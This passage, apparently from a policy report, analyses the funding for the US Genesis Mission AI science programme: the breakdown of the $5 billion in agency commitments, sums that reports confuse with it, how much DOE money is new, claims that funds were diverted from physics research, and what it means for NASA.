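On July 22, the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments but did not divide the sum by agency or year. The fullest public breakdowns are in GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (2026) and an article by Skinner (2026) for the nonprofit SSTI. The table combines them.

| Agency | Amount | Period | Purpose |
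|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | More than $200 million | Fiscal 2026 | Several challenges, including $30 million for the Digital Biosecurity Forge |
| Department of War | More than $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 | The same, with $150 million projected for the Forge |
| NSF | $380 million or $400 million | Four years | 20 automated laboratories |
| NSF | $83 million | Not given | Six centres for data systems, and planning grants |
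| NSF | Up to $100 million | Not given | Datasets for AI |
| NASA | No figure | Not given | Not given |

GovCon Wire gives a figure of $380 million for NSF's laboratories and mentions a partner, the Astera Institute, while Skinner gives $400 million. One figure may include money from the partner, but neither report explains the difference.

These entries add up to about $2.1 billion. The White House hasn't made clear whether it also counted DOE's earlier awards and its March call, which would bring the total to about $2.7 billion. So at least $2.3 billion has not been publicly attributed to any agency. That remainder includes the shares of NASA and the health, agriculture and environment agencies, but NASA's share can't be calculated from these numbers.

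NASA is one of the agencies expected to provide the $5 billion, though headlines could easily suggest that it is getting part of a new fund. Scientific American reported that Kratsios told a House committee the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. A newsletter from the Science Societies also lists NASA among the contributing agencies but gives no figure for its share.

NASA may not have to contribute much cash. The White House said agencies would contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. If officials put a dollar value on datasets, NASA could make a large commitment by sharing an archive it already maintains. Scientific American instead took the statement to mean that agencies would spend the $5 billion on those four things. The White House hasn't published enough detail to show which reading is correct.

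The sum combines one-year amounts with a four-year NSF programme, so it isn't a yearly budget either. The largest published part, the Department of War's $1.3 billion, was for a fiscal year that hadn't started when the department announced it.

### Other sums that reports confuse with it

| Amount | Where it comes from | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | DOE, December 2025 | Awards for AI models, robotics and automated laboratories |
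| $293 million | DOE, March 2026 | The call that led to the 278 projects |
| More than $5 billion | More than 15 agencies, July 2026 | Federal commitments |
| More than $800 million | Companies and other partners, July 2026 | Mostly computing, AI models and expertise |
| $1 billion | DOE and Japan, June 2026 | An international partnership |

Skinner's article mixes up two funding figures. It describes the 278 awards as "sharing up to $5 billion", which would average about $18 million each, but the call behind them offered $293 million, or about $1 million each. GovCIO Media's article also makes a smaller mistake. It describes the $5 billion in research investments as "from the White House", although the money is in the agencies' budgets.

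The partners' $800 million includes some direct funding, but also computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and research partnerships (Department of Energy, 2026). IBM, for example, offered up to $50 million in access to its quantum computers over five years. By November the partners' total had risen to $2.5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Companies usually value computing credits at their own prices, so $1 million in credits may cost the company much less to provide.

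### How much of the money is new

The order itself provided no money. DOE has had to find it in its existing budget and in one new law.

According to IFP, most of DOE's spending on the programme comes out of its regular yearly funding, either from the Office of Science, which has about $8 billion a year, or from money the laboratories may spend on research of their own choosing. The exception is money from the 2025 tax and spending law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, which gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for its nuclear security agency.

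new money ÷ first two rounds = $265 million ÷ ($320 million + $293 million) ≈ 43%

Even if DOE put all the money from that law into the first two rounds, the regular budget would still have to cover more than half.

For fiscal 2027, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new DOE office for AI and quantum technology, which would support the programme and build more AI supercomputers. Both chambers rejected the request, Wilkinson reports. In November, the Senate's appropriations committee released a draft with up to $467.8 million for Genesis Mission work in three existing DOE offices. That is about 39% of the request, although the two sums don't cover exactly the same things.

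Congress hadn't passed a final version by late November. DOE was running on a stopgap law that held its funding at fiscal 2026 levels until midnight on December 11. Agencies usually can't start new programmes under a stopgap, so a long delay could also hold up any call for work on NASA's challenges.

None of this would give money to NASA directly. Congress funds DOE and NASA through separate bills, so even if Gil got everything he wanted, NASA would benefit only through DOE's computers and any projects DOE chose to support. NASA would still have to pay its own specialists to choose, clean and check the data.

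That could be difficult. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut NASA's budget by about a quarter. Congress later kept it nearly level for fiscal 2026, but NASA still lost close to 4,000 employees, about a fifth of its workforce, mostly through an offer of paid leave to those who resigned. AI can search the records they left behind, but those won't include everything they knew, such as why a particular camera gave odd readings in a particular year.

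Kratsios told the House committee in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. If the total falls while agencies spend more on AI, funding for other research has to fall faster. Suppose an agency's research budget falls from $100 million to $95 million while its AI spending rises from $5 million to $15 million. The budget has fallen by 5%, but the money left for other research has fallen from $95 million to $80 million, or about 16%.

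### Whether the programme diverts money from other research

Critics say this is already happening at DOE. The most specific charge comes from Granted AI, a company that blogs about research grants. It claims that DOE moved money from some nuclear and particle physics programmes to the Genesis Mission, cutting their budgets by about a third for fiscal 2026, even though Congress had rejected most of the cuts the White House wanted. These budgets pay for graduate students, young researchers and experiments.

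The one-third figure comes from a company's blog, a weak source, so it needs checking against DOE's own accounts. DOE's first two rounds came to $613 million, less than 8% of one year's budget for the Office of Science, and some of that money came from elsewhere. The loss would be small if all the office's programmes shared it evenly. But if a few programmes had to supply most of the money, they could lose a third of their budgets while the office's total barely changed.

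Zhang writes that in a November interview Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds to the programme. Gil also told Wilkinson that the programme was "limited by funding" and needed more investment, and that he had been telling Congress so for many months. His appeal for new money is consistent with his denial, but it doesn't show where the earlier money came from. A table of DOE's research programmes before and after November 2025 would do more to settle the argument than either side's statements.

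A different criticism is that the programme relabels work already under way. IFP says the original 26 challenges drew largely on existing laboratory projects. For instance, the nuclear energy challenge builds on computer models of reactors at Idaho National Laboratory, and the power grid challenge builds on earlier simulations in Colorado. IFP still supports the programme and wants Congress to fund it if DOE sets clearer goals.

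DOE could relabel some existing projects and divert money to start others. Relabelling takes no one's grant away, but it makes the programme's spending look larger than it is, and the early results from those projects would have happened without the programme. If DOE takes money from particle physics to start something new, the programme's spending is real, but particle physics loses that funding.

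NASA could face either criticism. It was building foundation models with IBM long before July, and if it now counted that work towards the $5 billion, its commitment would add no new spending or research. If it paid for new projects out of its science budget, some other team would probably get less. That might still be worthwhile, since finding a planet in old data costs far less than launching a telescope to find one, but scientists can't judge until NASA publishes the amounts.

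The distrust goes beyond DOE. In April, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reported that agencies leading the government's AI work faced significant budget cuts. At the July hearing, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up, and about large gaps between what NSF had planned to spend in 2026 and what it had allocated. He said he wasn't aware of the details. Researchers still waiting for those grants have little reason to welcome NSF's new commitments to AI.

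### Putting the programme into law

Gil told Wilkinson that the programme can't succeed on the scale he wants "without Congress making it their own", and that he was working with both parties. Congress could do that by funding the programme and writing it into law. Gil describes the Genesis Mission as "a decade-long endeavor", but Trump's term ends in January 2029, and any later president could cancel the executive order without Congress's approval.

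IFP notes that both parties have usually supported AI research at the national laboratories, and that the Biden administration proposed a similar DOE programme, called FASST, which never got beyond planning. IFP advises Congress to first ask for measurable goals and a clear spending plan. It also wanted DOE to concentrate on fewer than the 26 challenges then on its list, pointing out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. The list has since grown to 33.

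A law's effect on NASA would depend on its wording. A law about DOE alone would protect the platform and leave NASA free to drop out. One that covered all the agencies could guarantee NASA a share of computing time, or require it to prepare its archive for AI by a certain date. That requirement could do harm if Congress didn't also fund it, because NASA would have to take the money from missions or from the scientists who use their data.
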